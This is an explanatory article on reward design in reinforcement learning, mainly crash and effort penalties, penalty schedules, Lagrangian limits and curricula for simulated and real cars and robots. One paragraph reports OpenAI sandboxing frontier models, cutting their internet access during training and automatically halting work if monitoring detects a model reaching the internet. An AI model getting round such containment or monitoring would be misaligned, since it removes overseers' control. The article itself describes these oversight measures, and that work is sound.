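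|---|---|---|
| Training track | 52.33 s | 53.63 s |
| First new track | 33.53 s | 37.53 s, one lap completed |
| Second new track | 23.61 s | No laps completed |

Sivashangaran and colleagues conclude that an explicit penalty makes the car timid and adds noise to learning. But it is hard to see why a 1-point penalty should matter when a crash already loses the car up to 500 points. The penalty matters more for a novice, which loses less reward by crashing, but even then the effect should be small. A car that averages half throttle and crashes after 20 steps earns about 23 points, and the penalty subtracts less than 1. Only a car that barely uses its throttle would lose about as much from the penalty as it earns by driving. Timidity would also explain slow laps better than unfinished ones.

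Chance could also plausibly explain the difference between the two agents in the table. The researchers report results for only one trained agent per reward, and performance varied considerably even within a single training run. After 10 million steps, the agent without the penalty could complete only three laps of its training track before crashing. A second run with the same reward might have differed from the first as much as these two agents did. The experiment shows that a car can learn to race without an explicit collision penalty, but it is weak evidence that a small penalty does harm.

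The agent trained without the penalty also drove a real one-tenth-scale car with no further training. On three small tracks that were new to it, its average laps took 9.56, 9.16 and 9.10 seconds. A human driver took 10.84, 10.54 and 10.30 seconds, and a conventional controller that had done well in a 2023 competition took between 12.38 and 12.84. The car's top speed on these tracks was 2 metres per second. In separate tests, it took a right-angled corner at constant speeds of up to 5 metres per second without weaving, although it ran wide at 5.

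The policy worked on a real car, but the researchers did not test the other agent there, so these results do not show whether leaving out the collision penalty helped.

### Ignoring, stopping or removing crashed cars

In traffic, a crash also affects other road users, so the designer must decide what happens to the crashed car. Cornelisse and colleagues discuss three options for this in GPUDrive, a simulator that recreates nine-second traffic scenes recorded on real roads. One policy controls all the cars in a scene, and each car has to reach its own goal.

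The simulator can let the car drive on after a crash, usually with a penalty. The agent then sees a wide range of situations, including what happens after a mistake. But an untrained car is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, and it can be penalized several times in one episode. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and each incident loses 0.75, a car that reaches its goal after two incidents scores −0.5. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that the value estimates can become too pessimistic, so the agent learns to avoid accelerating and its cars freeze. They recommend enough exploration early in training for the agent to experience successes as well as penalties.

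Alternatively, the simulator can remove a crashed car without a penalty. The car then scores 0, the same as one that never moves, so early failures cannot push value estimates below zero. In such short scenes, some cars are likely to reach their goals by accident, and the agent learns from the first ones that do. However, most untrained cars disappear within ten steps, so the agent rarely sees the later parts of a scene, and frequent restarts slow the simulator. The policy may also behave unrealistically if another simulator leaves crashed cars on the road.

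Stopping the car where it crashed is closest to what happens on a real road. The other cars then have to learn to drive around the wreck, which makes the task harder, especially early in training when crashes are frequent.

Cornelisse and colleagues offer this comparison as practical advice and do not report results for each option. They chose to ignore crashes for their final agents, with a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. After a day of training on one graphics processor, 99.8% of cars in 10,000 new scenes reached their goals, while 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road or touched its edge. Excluding cars that started next to their goals, the researchers report that 99.4% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

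The cars did not freeze, so a crash penalty need not cause freezing, at least when it is smaller than the reward for success. They still crashed about once every 30 minutes of driving, far more often than human drivers do. The scenes contained no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and each lasted only nine seconds, which left little time for an early mistake to cause a later crash.

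## Should the penalty change as the agent improves?

Knox and colleagues suggested starting with a small crash penalty, so that a novice driver can practise, and raising it to a realistic value later. Some designers fix the whole penalty schedule before training. Others adjust the penalty during training, based on how often the agent succeeds or how close it comes to a safety limit.

### How fast can the penalty rise?

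In the trip example, where practice lowers the crash chance q, driving scores better than waiting as long as the penalty C is below 1/q − 1. This ceiling rises from 1 for a novice to about 4.5 after 100 trips and 10 after 170.

Suppose the designer raises C steadily from 0 to 10 over 300 decisions. The penalty stays below the ceiling throughout, so the agent keeps driving and soon completes its 170 trips. If C rises over 170 decisions instead, the penalty exceeds the ceiling after about 28 trips, and the agent goes back to waiting. It then drives only when it explores, on 2.5% of its decisions, and needs about 5,700 more decisions to make the other 142 trips. With C fixed at 10 from the start, it would have needed about 6,800 decisions, so a ramp that is slightly too fast loses most of the benefit.

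The designer cannot calculate the ceiling in advance, because it depends on how quickly the agent learns. Raising the penalty slowly makes it less likely to exceed the ceiling, but leaves less time to train at the full penalty.

### The robot that stood still

The best-known penalty schedule comes from work on ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained it in simulation to follow speed commands. Small penalties on joint torque and joint speed led to unnatural movements, while large ones made the robot stand still. Standing still avoids most movement penalties, so an agent that has not yet learned to walk has little reason to try.

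Their solution was to multiply every cost, except the one for missing the commanded speed, by a factor k that rises towards 1. After each training iteration, the factor changes according to

new k = (old k)^0.997

The value of k starts at 0.3, and each iteration raises it to the power 0.997. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 makes it slightly larger, so k keeps growing but never passes 1. After j iterations, k equals 0.3 raised to the power 0.997^j.

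The table illustrates this with an invented example. Walking earns 1 point per step and standing earns 0. At full strength, the effort penalties are 2 points per step for a clumsy gait and 0.5 for an efficient one.

| Iteration | Factor k | Score of a clumsy gait | Score of an efficient gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 250 | 0.57 | −0.13 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.76 | −0.53 | 0.62 |
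| 1,000 | 0.94 | −0.88 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.997 | −0.99 | 0.50 |

A clumsy gait scores higher than standing still until k reaches 0.5, at about iteration 184, so the robot has until then to find a gait that wastes less effort. Without the schedule, the clumsy gait would score −1 from the first iteration.

Hwangbo and colleagues advise setting the starting value by checking whether the robot tends to stand still in the first hundred iterations, and the exponent so that k is close to 1 by the end of training. They suspect that many other rising schedules would work about as well. The trained policy ran at 1.5 metres per second on the real robot, 25% faster than the previous record for that machine. The experiments compared models of the robot's motors, not penalty schedules, so they do not show how much the schedule contributed.

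The schedule was also used mainly for penalties on movement. An effort penalty applies at every step a novice agent takes, whereas a crash penalty applies only occasionally. Both can make an idle policy score best, but the schedule's success with effort penalties is only indirect evidence that it would work for crash penalties.

### Letting success set the pace

A designer can avoid guessing how fast to raise the penalties by tying them to the agent's performance. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes training for 1,012 simulated robot bodies with two, four or six legs. A coefficient between 0 and 1 multiplies all the penalties. It rises by 0.01 when the robot finishes an episode without falling and keeps its average speed error below 0.4 metres per second. Otherwise it falls by 0.01.

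The full penalties therefore apply only after at least 100 successful episodes, and they shrink again if the robot fails more than half the time. Such a rule would have lowered the penalty in the trip example when the agent stopped driving. It also suits a project with a thousand different bodies, since no single preset ramp is likely to match how fast they all learn.

*GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule to train ANYmal to place its feet on chosen targets. The penalty for wrong or broken footholds starts at zero and grows with the difficulty level. The level goes up when the robot completes at least ten stages of a footstep plan and down when it completes fewer than five.

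Neither study tests its penalty schedule against a fixed penalty. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* credits the schedule with making training less sensitive to the exact penalty weights, which is plausible but unmeasured. In both studies, the coefficient or level that sets the penalties also controls other kinds of difficulty, such as random pushes or rougher ground, so the robots' success is little evidence of what the penalties do on their own.

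### What happens without the schedule

In three studies, agents did worse without a schedule than with one. But each study either removed, or may have removed, something else at the same time, or tested a schedule that did not change the crash penalty.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) increased all penalties linearly from zero to full strength during training, because the small four-legged robot otherwise tended to stand still. The paper averaged three training runs for each condition. Robots trained without this schedule learned more slowly, varied more between runs and ended with a lower reward. They incurred low penalties but followed speed commands poorly.

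Another group of robots kept the penalty schedule but trained on rough ground from the start instead of only near the end, and they also followed commands poorly. The study describes the first group only as trained without a curriculum, so those robots may have trained on rough ground early too. If so, the ground could account for part of the difference.

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example in road traffic of a rising collision penalty. In its system, PHASE, one policy controls all the cars and lorries on a simulated highway. Reaching a goal earns 3.3 points. The penalty for causing a collision grows from 1 point to 2.69, and the penalty for hitting the road edge grows from 0.9 to about 2.4. A small reward for getting closer to the goal fades to zero. The reward for arriving also becomes stricter,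 and by the end a vehicle that arrives with both the wrong speed and angle gets 1% of it.

The researchers tested the policy on 512 scenes recorded on German highways. Vehicles reached their goals without causing a collision 96.3% of the time with the curriculum and 83.9% without it. Much of the difference came from vehicles hitting the road edge, which rose from 1.2% to 7.8% without the curriculum, while collisions between vehicles rose from 0.7% to 2.3%. But the full curriculum also made traffic denser and lane changes more frequent late in training, and the researchers did not test the effect of these changes separately from that of the changing penalties, so the penalties may have produced most of the gain or very little of it.

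Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, separated the effect of lengthening the routes from the effect of changing the reward weights. They trained cars in CARLA over five stages, lengthening the routes from 10–20 metres to 100–150 metres. Over the same stages, they raised the weight on following the route from 0.2 to 1, on smooth driving from 0.1 to 0.3, and on obeying traffic lights from 0 to 1, while lowering the weight on progress from 1 to 0.75. To switch off either schedule, they held it at its final setting throughout training. They then tested each car on the same 100 long routes.

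| Reward weights | Route length and strictness | Routes finished | Average share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change by stage | Change by stage | 99% | 96% |
| Change by stage | Final setting throughout | 90% | 90% |
| Final setting throughout | Change by stage | 72% | 90% |
| Final setting throughout | Final setting throughout | 55% | 87% |

Changing the weights raised the success rate by 27 percentage points when the routes also grew, and by 35 when they did not. Each row comes from a single training run, so another run could have given quite different figures.

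The experiment is also weaker evidence about idleness than it looks. Even the car with neither schedule covered 87% of the average route, so it had not learned to stay parked. There was also no other traffic to hit. The crash penalty stayed at 60 points while the reward for arriving grew with distance and stage, from 75 points for a 15-metre route in the first stage to 1,300 for a 125-metre route in the last. The penalty therefore became much smaller relative to the reward as training went on.

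The evidence favours introducing demands gradually, at least in simulation, but it does not yet isolate the effect of a crash penalty that starts small and grows.

### Raising the penalty until the agent meets a limit

A designer who knows the acceptable crash rate can set it as the limit d in a constrained Markov decision process and let an algorithm search for the penalty. Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one with an adjustable penalty. The agent maximises

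return − λ × cost

and the algorithm regularly updates the Lagrange multiplier λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how quickly λ changes. If each crash counts as a cost of 1, λ is the current crash penalty. It rises while the agent crashes too often, falls when the agent is safer than it needs to be, and never drops below zero, since a negative value would reward crashing.

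Many designers start λ at zero, which makes the method a rising penalty schedule. The untrained agent drives with no penalty at first, and the penalty grows for as long as the crash rate exceeds the limit.

The method can also get an idle agent to act again. A parked car has no crashes, so it meets the limit, and λ falls until driving has a higher expected return than staying parked. A large fixed penalty would keep the car parked. Lowering λ works only if the agent's estimates reflect the change. An agent that estimates reward and crashes separately can recombine the two whenever λ changes. An agent with a single estimate, learned when the penalty was high, has to explore to update it.

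### Why the multiplier overshoots

Suppose the limit is 10 crashes per 100 trips and an agent trained without a penalty has 50. With a penalty of λ, the best policy has 50 − 10λ crashes per 100 trips, or none once λ passes 5, so λ should be 4 to meet the limit exactly. But each update moves the agent only a fifth of the way to the best policy for the current λ. λ rises by 0.05 for each crash per 100 trips above the limit and falls by 0.05 for each one below it.

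At the first update, the excess is 40 crashes per 100 trips, so λ rises from 0 to 2. The agent improves a little, to 46 crashes, which reduces the excess to 36, and λ rises by another 1.8. λ reaches the right value early in the third update, but the agent still has 39 crashes, so λ keeps rising. The second and third columns of the table show the rest.

| Update | λ, basic rule | Crashes per 100 trips | λ with proportional term | Crashes per 100 trips |
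|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 46.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 25.1 | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 18 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 24 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| 28 | 3.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 |

By the time the agent reaches its limit, λ is twice as large as it should be. The agent becomes far more cautious than necessary, with about one crash per 100 trips. Then λ falls too far, and the agent exceeds the limit again for about ten updates. This happens because λ adds up past excesses. It can start to fall only once the agent is below the limit, and by then the total is large.

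A thermostat or cruise control that responds only to accumulated error tends to swing back and forth in the same way. PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control adds a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Stooke and colleagues applied PID control to λ in 2020. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) explain that the ordinary update corresponds to integral control alone, and count the PID version among the most successful methods of its time.

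The last two columns of the table show the effect of adding a proportional term, which raises the penalty by 0.2 for each crash above the limit and lowers it by 0.2 for each crash below. The penalty now responds immediately to the crash rate and falls as the agent improves. The agent is still too cautious for a while, but its crash rate never drops below 4 and then settles at the limit without exceeding it again. A derivative term would raise λ when crashes become more frequent, even before the agent exceeds the limit, and lower it when they become rarer.

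The proportional term hurts a novice agent because it removes the lenient start. In the example, λ jumps to 10 at the first update, when the agent still crashes on half its trips. If the agent can choose to wait, as in the trip example, a penalty of 10 is enough to make waiting the better choice. Damping the oscillation and encouraging early practice are separate aims, and a setting that helps one may hinder the other.

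In some problems, the multiplier λ never settles on one value. For the delivery robot that can take a shortcut across a road, λ would keep crossing 50, the penalty at which the best policy changes, so the collision rate would alternate between 2% and zero. The robot could meet its 1% limit on average over training, but the policy the designer saves at the end would be either too risky or more cautious than required.

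### Starting strict and loosening later

Sootla and colleagues propose the opposite of a rising penalty. Their method, Simmer, gives the agent a safety budget, the total cost it may incur in an episode. The budget starts much smaller than its target and grows to it as training goes on. They had noticed that smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training, and they suggest that a strict budget lets the agent quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe.

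The agent's state includes its remaining budget. Suppose a robot may spend 10 seconds per trip in a hazardous area, and two safe routes cross. On the first route, the robot spends 8 seconds in the area before the crossing and 2 after it. On the second, it spends 2 before and 8 after. If it arrives on the first route and leaves on the second, it spends 16 seconds in the area. At the crossing, the robot cannot tell from its position alone which way to continue, but it can tell from its remaining budget.

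A preset schedule could raise the budget before the agent is ready. Sootla and colleagues offer two versions that respond to results. One uses a proportional-integral controller, and the other uses Q-learning to decide whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. After an unsafe round of training, the Q-learner receives a reward of 2 for lowering the budget and a penalty of 1 for anything else. After a very safe round, it receives a reward of 2 for raising the budget, a reward of 1 for keeping it and a penalty of 1 for lowering it.

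In their experiments, the scheduled budgets could reduce violations during training. When the limit applied to average cost, they could also stabilise training and improve performance. But the method assumes that the agent can solve the task under every budget in the schedule, including the strictest. A robot that can go around a hazard satisfies this assumption because it can reach the goal even with a budget of zero. An agent learning to drive on a busy road may not, and a strict early budget could keep it parked, just as a large early penalty would.

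Whether to start with a strict or lenient penalty depends on how much harm early failures would do and whether the agent can practise safely. In a simulator, where crashes do little harm, a lenient penalty lets the agent gain more experience. A strict start makes more sense for a machine that a fall could wreck, provided the machine can still learn something useful under that penalty.

### Weights that respond within a single step

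An ordinary Lagrange multiplier changes only between batches of experience. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) suggests that this delay may explain why such methods break limits early in training, since the multiplier may need many updates to grow from near zero to a useful size. The paper's method, ROGER, calculates new weights at every time step based on how close the robot is to its limits.

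For a walking robot with a limit on how far its body may tilt, the rule is

weight on tilt penalty = (tilt / limit)², up to a maximum of 1

weight on speed = 1 − weight on tilt penalty

ROGER uses a cautious estimate of tilt instead of the average, allowing for three standard deviations of variation between attempts. The speed reward has a weight of 0.99 when this estimate is at 10% of the limit, 0.75 at half the limit, 0.19 at 90%, and zero at the limit. With several limits, the method adds up the squared ratios of each estimate to its limit and divides the penalty weight in the same proportions. If sideways tilt is at 30% of its limit and forward tilt at 40%, speed keeps a weight of 0.75, and the two penalties get 0.09 and 0.16.

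A robot standing upright is far from its limits, so nearly all the reward's weight is on moving forward. The penalties grow only when the robot begins to sway. This encourages an untrained robot to start walking while still discouraging falls.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong first tested the method on a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot with a tilt limit of about 10 degrees. They trained each type of agent for 500 episodes in at least ten runs.

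| Method | Tilt during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | Over 30° | About 0.6 m/s |
| Fixed penalty, tuned by search | 3 violations in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| Lagrangian method | Up to about 20° | Not compared here |
| CRPO | No violations in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 violation in 50,000 steps | About 0.6 m/s |

The CRPO method ignores the main reward whenever the agent exceeds a limit by more than a set tolerance. ROGER was about as safe as CRPO and the fixed penalty, and its robots walked about twice as fast. The fixed penalty was that safe only after a search over possible values, and on a real robot, the values that failed could cause falls.

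They then trained the real robot from scratch in five trials, each lasting about an hour and consisting of 300 episodes. It never fell. Its speed reached 0.1 metres per second after 50 episodes and 0.3 after 250, and its tilt stayed within the limit. The robot dragged a wheeled frame with slack ropes that would have caught it if it fell but did not hold it up.

The result is impressive for learning on a heavy machine, though it was partly due to the way the robot moved. Its controller produced smooth, rhythmic steps and varied them between episodes, without adding random noise to every movement. On a simulated one-legged hopper, which is much less stable, ROGER cut the average tilt by 59% and increased the distance covered by 20% compared with the standard reward, but it could not rule out falls. The hopper took longer to start making progress when the researchers halved its limits.

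ROGER also needs a warning signal that increases before an accident. Tilt works because a robot leans before it falls. A collision record stays at zero until the car hits something, so a designer applying ROGER to driving would need a continuous measure such as distance or time to collision.

### Does a lenient start leave bad habits?

An agent that begins with a small penalty may learn a fast, careless way of doing the task and then have to unlearn it. Raising the penalty later can still make the careful way the better choice. Suppose a fast route earns 1 point with a 10% chance of a crash, and a careful route earns 0.8 with a 1% chance. A crash forfeits those points and incurs a penalty C. When C is 0.5, the fast route is worth 0.85 on average and the careful one about 0.79, so the agent takes the fast route. When C rises to 10, the fast route is worth −0.1 and the careful one about 0.69.

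Raising the penalty makes the agent's old estimate of the fast route much too high, but the agent is still driving that route, so it will soon correct the estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the first crash at the new penalty lowers the estimate from 0.85 to about −0.24, and the agent switches routes. Starting with too harsh a penalty, by contrast, risks the hot stove effect.

For a rising penalty to work, the agent must have already tried the careful route and must still be exploring enough to try it again. If exploration has faded by the time the penalty rises, or the policy has narrowed to one way of driving, stopping may be the best alternative the agent has found. An agent that learns from stored experience must also recalculate old rewards, because a crash recorded early in training would otherwise still carry the lower penalty. ROGER avoids this by storing rewards and penalties separately.

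The experimental evidence is only suggestive. Aractingi and colleagues' robots began training with almost no penalties and still ended with an efficient gait, so they unlearned whatever wasteful movements they had picked up. Qiu and colleagues found that the changing rewards and traffic could destabilise standard proximal policy optimisation, and they used a version that makes more cautious updates. Replacing it with the standard algorithm lowered the success rate from 96.3% to 91.9%.

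Saleem and Kim's cars are a more worrying case. They had no reason to stop at red lights during the first two stages, and they ran all three they met in the second. The share fell once the rule took effect, but the final policy still ran 347 of 986 red lights across eight towns, or 35%. Early habits, a weak penalty or too little practice might be to blame. The researchers do not report a comparable figure for the car trained with the full rule from the start. Training several agents that differ only in when the rule begins would show whether the delay matters.

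Hwangbo and colleagues' starting value of 0.3 is a sensible compromise. The agent receives some penalty for bad behaviour from the first step, so it has an incentive to use the better of two gaits even before the full penalties apply.

### What the early crashes cost

Starting with a lenient penalty concentrates crashes early in training, when the agent is still a novice, as in the trip example. The schedule is designed to do this with a simulated car, but those early crashes are a reason not to use it with a real one.

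Methods that adjust the penalty automatically also have this drawback. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite an earlier study in which a four-legged robot trained with CRPO broke its limits about 960 times per 1,000 episodes. In their own simulation, the same method had no violations. The gap suggests that the robot, the controller and the choice of limit matter at least as much as the rule for setting the penalty, so a violation rate measured on one machine may not carry over to another.

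Rare accidents make automatic adjustment even harder. Suppose the limit is one crash per 10,000 trips, and the algorithm updates λ every 100 trips. If the agent exactly meets the limit, about 99% of batches contain no crash, and each of these lowers λ slightly. A batch with one crash raises it by 99 times as much. The penalty therefore falls slowly between crashes and jumps after each one, even though the agent's true crash rate has not changed. If λ starts at zero, there is no penalty until the first crash.

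Finally, the limit may allow more than the designer intends. A limit on average cost treats two trips with a cost of 25 each the same as one trip with no cost and one with 50. Sootla and colleagues also consider a stricter limit, which the agent must meet on every trip with probability one. This rules out the occasional disastrous trip, but in traffic the car may be able to meet it only by staying parked. The stricter limit also doesn't make training safe. Sootla and colleagues point out that an agent without a model of its surroundings will almost certainly enter unsafe states while learning to avoid them, however its designer schedules the penalty.

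## Can training begin where mistakes are cheap?

A designer can keep the crash penalty at its full value throughout training and make the early conditions easier or less dangerous. The agent starts on empty roads, on short routes or at low speed, and moves to harder conditions as it improves.

In the trip example, driving is worthwhile only if the crash chance q is below 1/(1 + C). A penalty schedule raises that threshold by temporarily keeping C small, whereas easier conditions lower q. With C = 10, the threshold is 9.1%. A novice that would crash on only 5% of trips in an empty car park therefore has a reason to practise there, even under the full penalty.

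### Fewer crashes on the way to competence

Whatever the penalty, the agent in the trip example crashed about 41 times in its first 170 trips, the number it needed before driving became worthwhile at C = 10. Training in easier conditions can reduce the number of crashes. Suppose that at every level of skill, the agent is a tenth as likely to crash in a car park as on the road, and that everything it learns there applies on the road. After 170 trips in the car park, its chance of crashing on the road has fallen from 50% to 9.1%, and it has crashed only about four times.

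The agent could also move on sooner, but this has no benefit here because it learns as much from a trip in the car park as from a trip on the road. The agent keeps driving as long as its crash chance stays below 9.1%, so it can start in conditions with up to 18% of the road's danger. The danger can then double about every 69 trips, because the agent takes that long to halve its crash chance. At that pace, it would have about 15 crashes in 170 trips.

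In practice, a car-park trip usually teaches the agent less than a road trip. If it teaches half as much, the agent needs 340 car-park trips and has about eight crashes, far fewer than 41. If it teaches nothing, the agent arrives on the road with a 50% chance of crashing and goes back to waiting.

### Making each crash less harmful

A designer can also make each crash less damaging without making crashes rarer. A car moving at 2 metres per second has a hundredth of the kinetic energy it has at 20. A crash in a simulator damages nothing, and a crash on a closed track may wreck the car but won't hit bystanders. Training on public roads comes last because a crash there could.

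In a simulator, an agent can crash as many times as it needs to learn, incurring the full penalty each time, whereas an empty road gives it few crashes to learn from. But a simulator alone doesn't give an inexperienced agent a reason to drive, because each crash penalty lowers its return just as much there. A designer may therefore want to start with light traffic in the simulator too.

Before each move to more dangerous conditions, the designer needs evidence that the agent is ready. If the agent completes N independent trips without a crash, its chance of crashing on any one trip is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 3,000 crash-free trips, that limit is about one in 1,000. It applies only to the conditions of those trips, so a limit calculated from simulated trips may not hold for a real car.

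OpenAI limits the harm of mistakes in a similar way when it trains AI models. In October, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the company would no longer let its most advanced models reach the internet during training, following a series of incidents. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, during research. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. Mistakes made in a sandbox are less likely to affect anyone outside it, but good behaviour there is incomplete evidence of how a model will behave with live access.

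### Stages set by hand

The simplest way to choose stages is to set them in advance. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios*, Tao, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated car that had to reverse into tight spaces. They generated starting positions by driving the car out of the space, so a way back always existed. Over eight stages, the starting positions moved farther from the space and the car's angle varied more. The last stage used recorded starting positions.

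The rewards stayed the same throughout. The agent earned 3 points for stopping within 20 centimetres and 3 degrees of the target. It lost 3 points for a collision or for straying too far, and 0.01 points per step. The researchers tested the agent on 51 parking layouts from real-world data and compared it with a conventional planner that searches for a path.

| Planner | Success rate | Changes of direction per path |
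|---|---|---|
| Conventional search | 47.1% | 3.2 |
| Learned, with stages | 62.7% | 53.4 |
| Learned, with stages and action chunking | 92.2% | 4.3 |
| Learned, without stages | Nearly zero | Not reported |

With action chunking, the agent chose four small movements at a time, which stopped it from constantly switching between forward and reverse. Chunking did not help without the stages.

The stages probably worked mainly by making success possible, since an agent that moves at random will sometimes reach a 20-centimetre target from nearby but almost never from across a car park. Tao and colleagues also expected fewer collisions in the early stages, but they do not report collision counts.

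The stages also changed what the fixed rewards encouraged. In the last stage, an episode could last 1,000 steps, so an agent that never found the target lost 10 points for time, while one that crashed immediately lost about 3. In the first stage, the limit was 100 steps, so an agent that never found the target lost only 1 point, less than it would have lost by crashing. By the time episodes were long enough for crashing to lose fewer points than running out of time, the agent could already park. This explanation follows from the reward values, but the researchers did not test it.

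The researchers tested the agent on the same layouts and starting positions it had trained on, so the 92.2% does not show how well it would park in a new place. Its success rate fell in open spaces, which were rare in training. The stages also do not transfer easily to other manoeuvres such as parallel parking, so a designer would have to write new ones.

### Choosing scenes by success rate

Tens of thousands of traffic scenes are too many to put in order by hand, so Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of training scenes in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*. They used GPUDrive, the same simulator of short recorded traffic scenes as Cornelisse and colleagues, and kept the same rewards of 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. They let cars drive on after a crash.

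Their system scores each scene after the agents have tried it, and repeats scenes with high scores more often. It also mixes in new scenes and ones it has not used for a while. One of the scores is

p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of cars that reach their goals. The score is highest, at 0.25, when half the cars succeed. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and to zero when all or none succeed, because the agents have little to learn from a scene they always complete and can make little progress on one they never do. A stricter version counts only cars that arrive without a collision or leaving the road. Other scores estimate regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible in that scene.

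With 1,000 training scenes, the curricula reached a 99% success rate on new scenes a billion steps sooner than uniform random selection and cut training time by 77%. The best curricula needed over 55% fewer steps with 10,000 scenes and 72% fewer with 80,000. The advantage also held on a smaller graphics processor that ran 100 scenes at once instead of 800.

Choosing training scenes by the number of vehicles was less reliable than using the adaptive curriculum. With 1,000 scenes, the adaptive curriculum reached the same success rate 40% sooner than a rule that always favoured light traffic, and 66% sooner than one that always favoured heavy traffic. But with 80,000 scenes, the heavy-traffic rule did as well as the adaptive curriculum. Neither rule moved from light to heavy traffic during training, so the comparison does not test the usual advice to start on empty roads.

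The researchers also tried letting the system repeat only the 100 highest-scoring scenes out of 1,000. Final performance was the same, but collisions stayed higher for the first 600 policy updates because the agents spent less time on the many other scenes in which they still made dangerous mistakes.

A 99% success rate is weak evidence of safety here because the goals in the test scenes were only about one second's drive away. The curricula also made the cars drive less like people, scoring 0.63 to 0.66 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.69 for random scene selection. The reward function did not encourage human-like driving, and changing the choice of scenes could not make up for that.

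This kind of curriculum saves computing time, but it may not reduce crashes, since it selects scenes in which the agents often fail. The small penalty makes training on these scenes workable. If every failure were a crash, an attempt with a 50% success rate would score an average of 0.125 points at C = 0.75, but −4.5 at C = 10. With the larger penalty, a designer would need scenes that the agent already completes more than 91% of the time for attempts to have a positive average score, even though the agent might learn more from harder ones.

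### A teacher that learns which safeguards to use

When failures are serious, the stages can include safeguards that prevent them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare this to teaching a child to ride a bike, first with training wheels, then with an adult ready to catch the child, and later with only elbow and knee guards. In their method, a program called the teacher selects safeguards for a learning agent called the student.

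Each safeguard has a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the student to safety when the student enters one. If the student cannot reach a failure state without passing through a trigger state, it cannot fail during training. The teacher does not need to be able to do the task. It tries a sequence of safeguards on one student, measures how well that student performs at the end, and adjusts the sequence for the next student. It also learns how well a student should be performing before switching it to the next safeguard.

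In a grid world with hazardous lakes, one safeguard sent the student back to the start whenever it came too close to the water. Students trained only with this safeguard did not explore far enough to reach the goal. Students trained only with a second safeguard, which moved them back just one step, found the goal but then stopped improving, because the real task did not let them recover so easily. After training 30 students, the teacher had learned to begin with the one-step safeguard and then switch to the one that sent students back to the start.

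The researchers also tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground it could not sense. The safeguards stopped the craft and moved it to safety if it left a funnel-shaped region above the pad, or if it was tilting or falling too fast over the pad. The table shows averages for ten students per method.

| Safeguard during training | Failures during training | Success rate without safeguard | Failure rate without safeguard |
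|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The narrow funnel made the pad easier to find, but students saw little of the space outside it. The wide funnel was closer to the real task but made learning slow. The teacher used the narrow funnel first and produced students nearly as good as the unprotected ones, with about 1/770 as many failures during training.

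The same sequence also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller neural network. These students averaged between two and three failures instead of well over a thousand. A designer might therefore train the teacher on simulated students and then use it with a real machine, as Turchetta and colleagues suggest, but somebody still has to build safeguards that work on that machine. Sootla and colleagues also note that their own method needs no teacher trained in advance, because it adjusts the safety budget while the agent learns.

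### A speed limit that rises as the car learns

An agent's uncertainty can also determine when it moves on to riskier conditions. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a real one-tenth-scale rally car to drive fast around an outdoor course. The car learned from scratch on the course itself and was rewarded for its speed towards the next checkpoint.

The method changes the critic, the part of the agent that estimates returns. Several neural networks each predict the possible returns and their probabilities. The agent pools these predictions and chooses actions based on the average of the worst predicted returns, such as the worst 10%. This average is called conditional value at risk.

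Suppose the car approaches an unfamiliar bump at speed. Four of five networks predict 100 points for certain, while the fifth predicts equal chances of 100 points and of a rollover worth 0. The pooled chance of a rollover is 10%. The average return is 90, but the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is 0, so the agent slows down. If the bump turns out to be safe, the networks' predictions converge and the worst-10% average rises towards 100.

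A larger crash penalty could not replace this caution. It lowers the estimated return of actions the networks already associate with a crash, but has no effect on an unfamiliar action that no network associates with one. Disagreement among the networks about other parts of the return can still lower that action's worst-case estimate.

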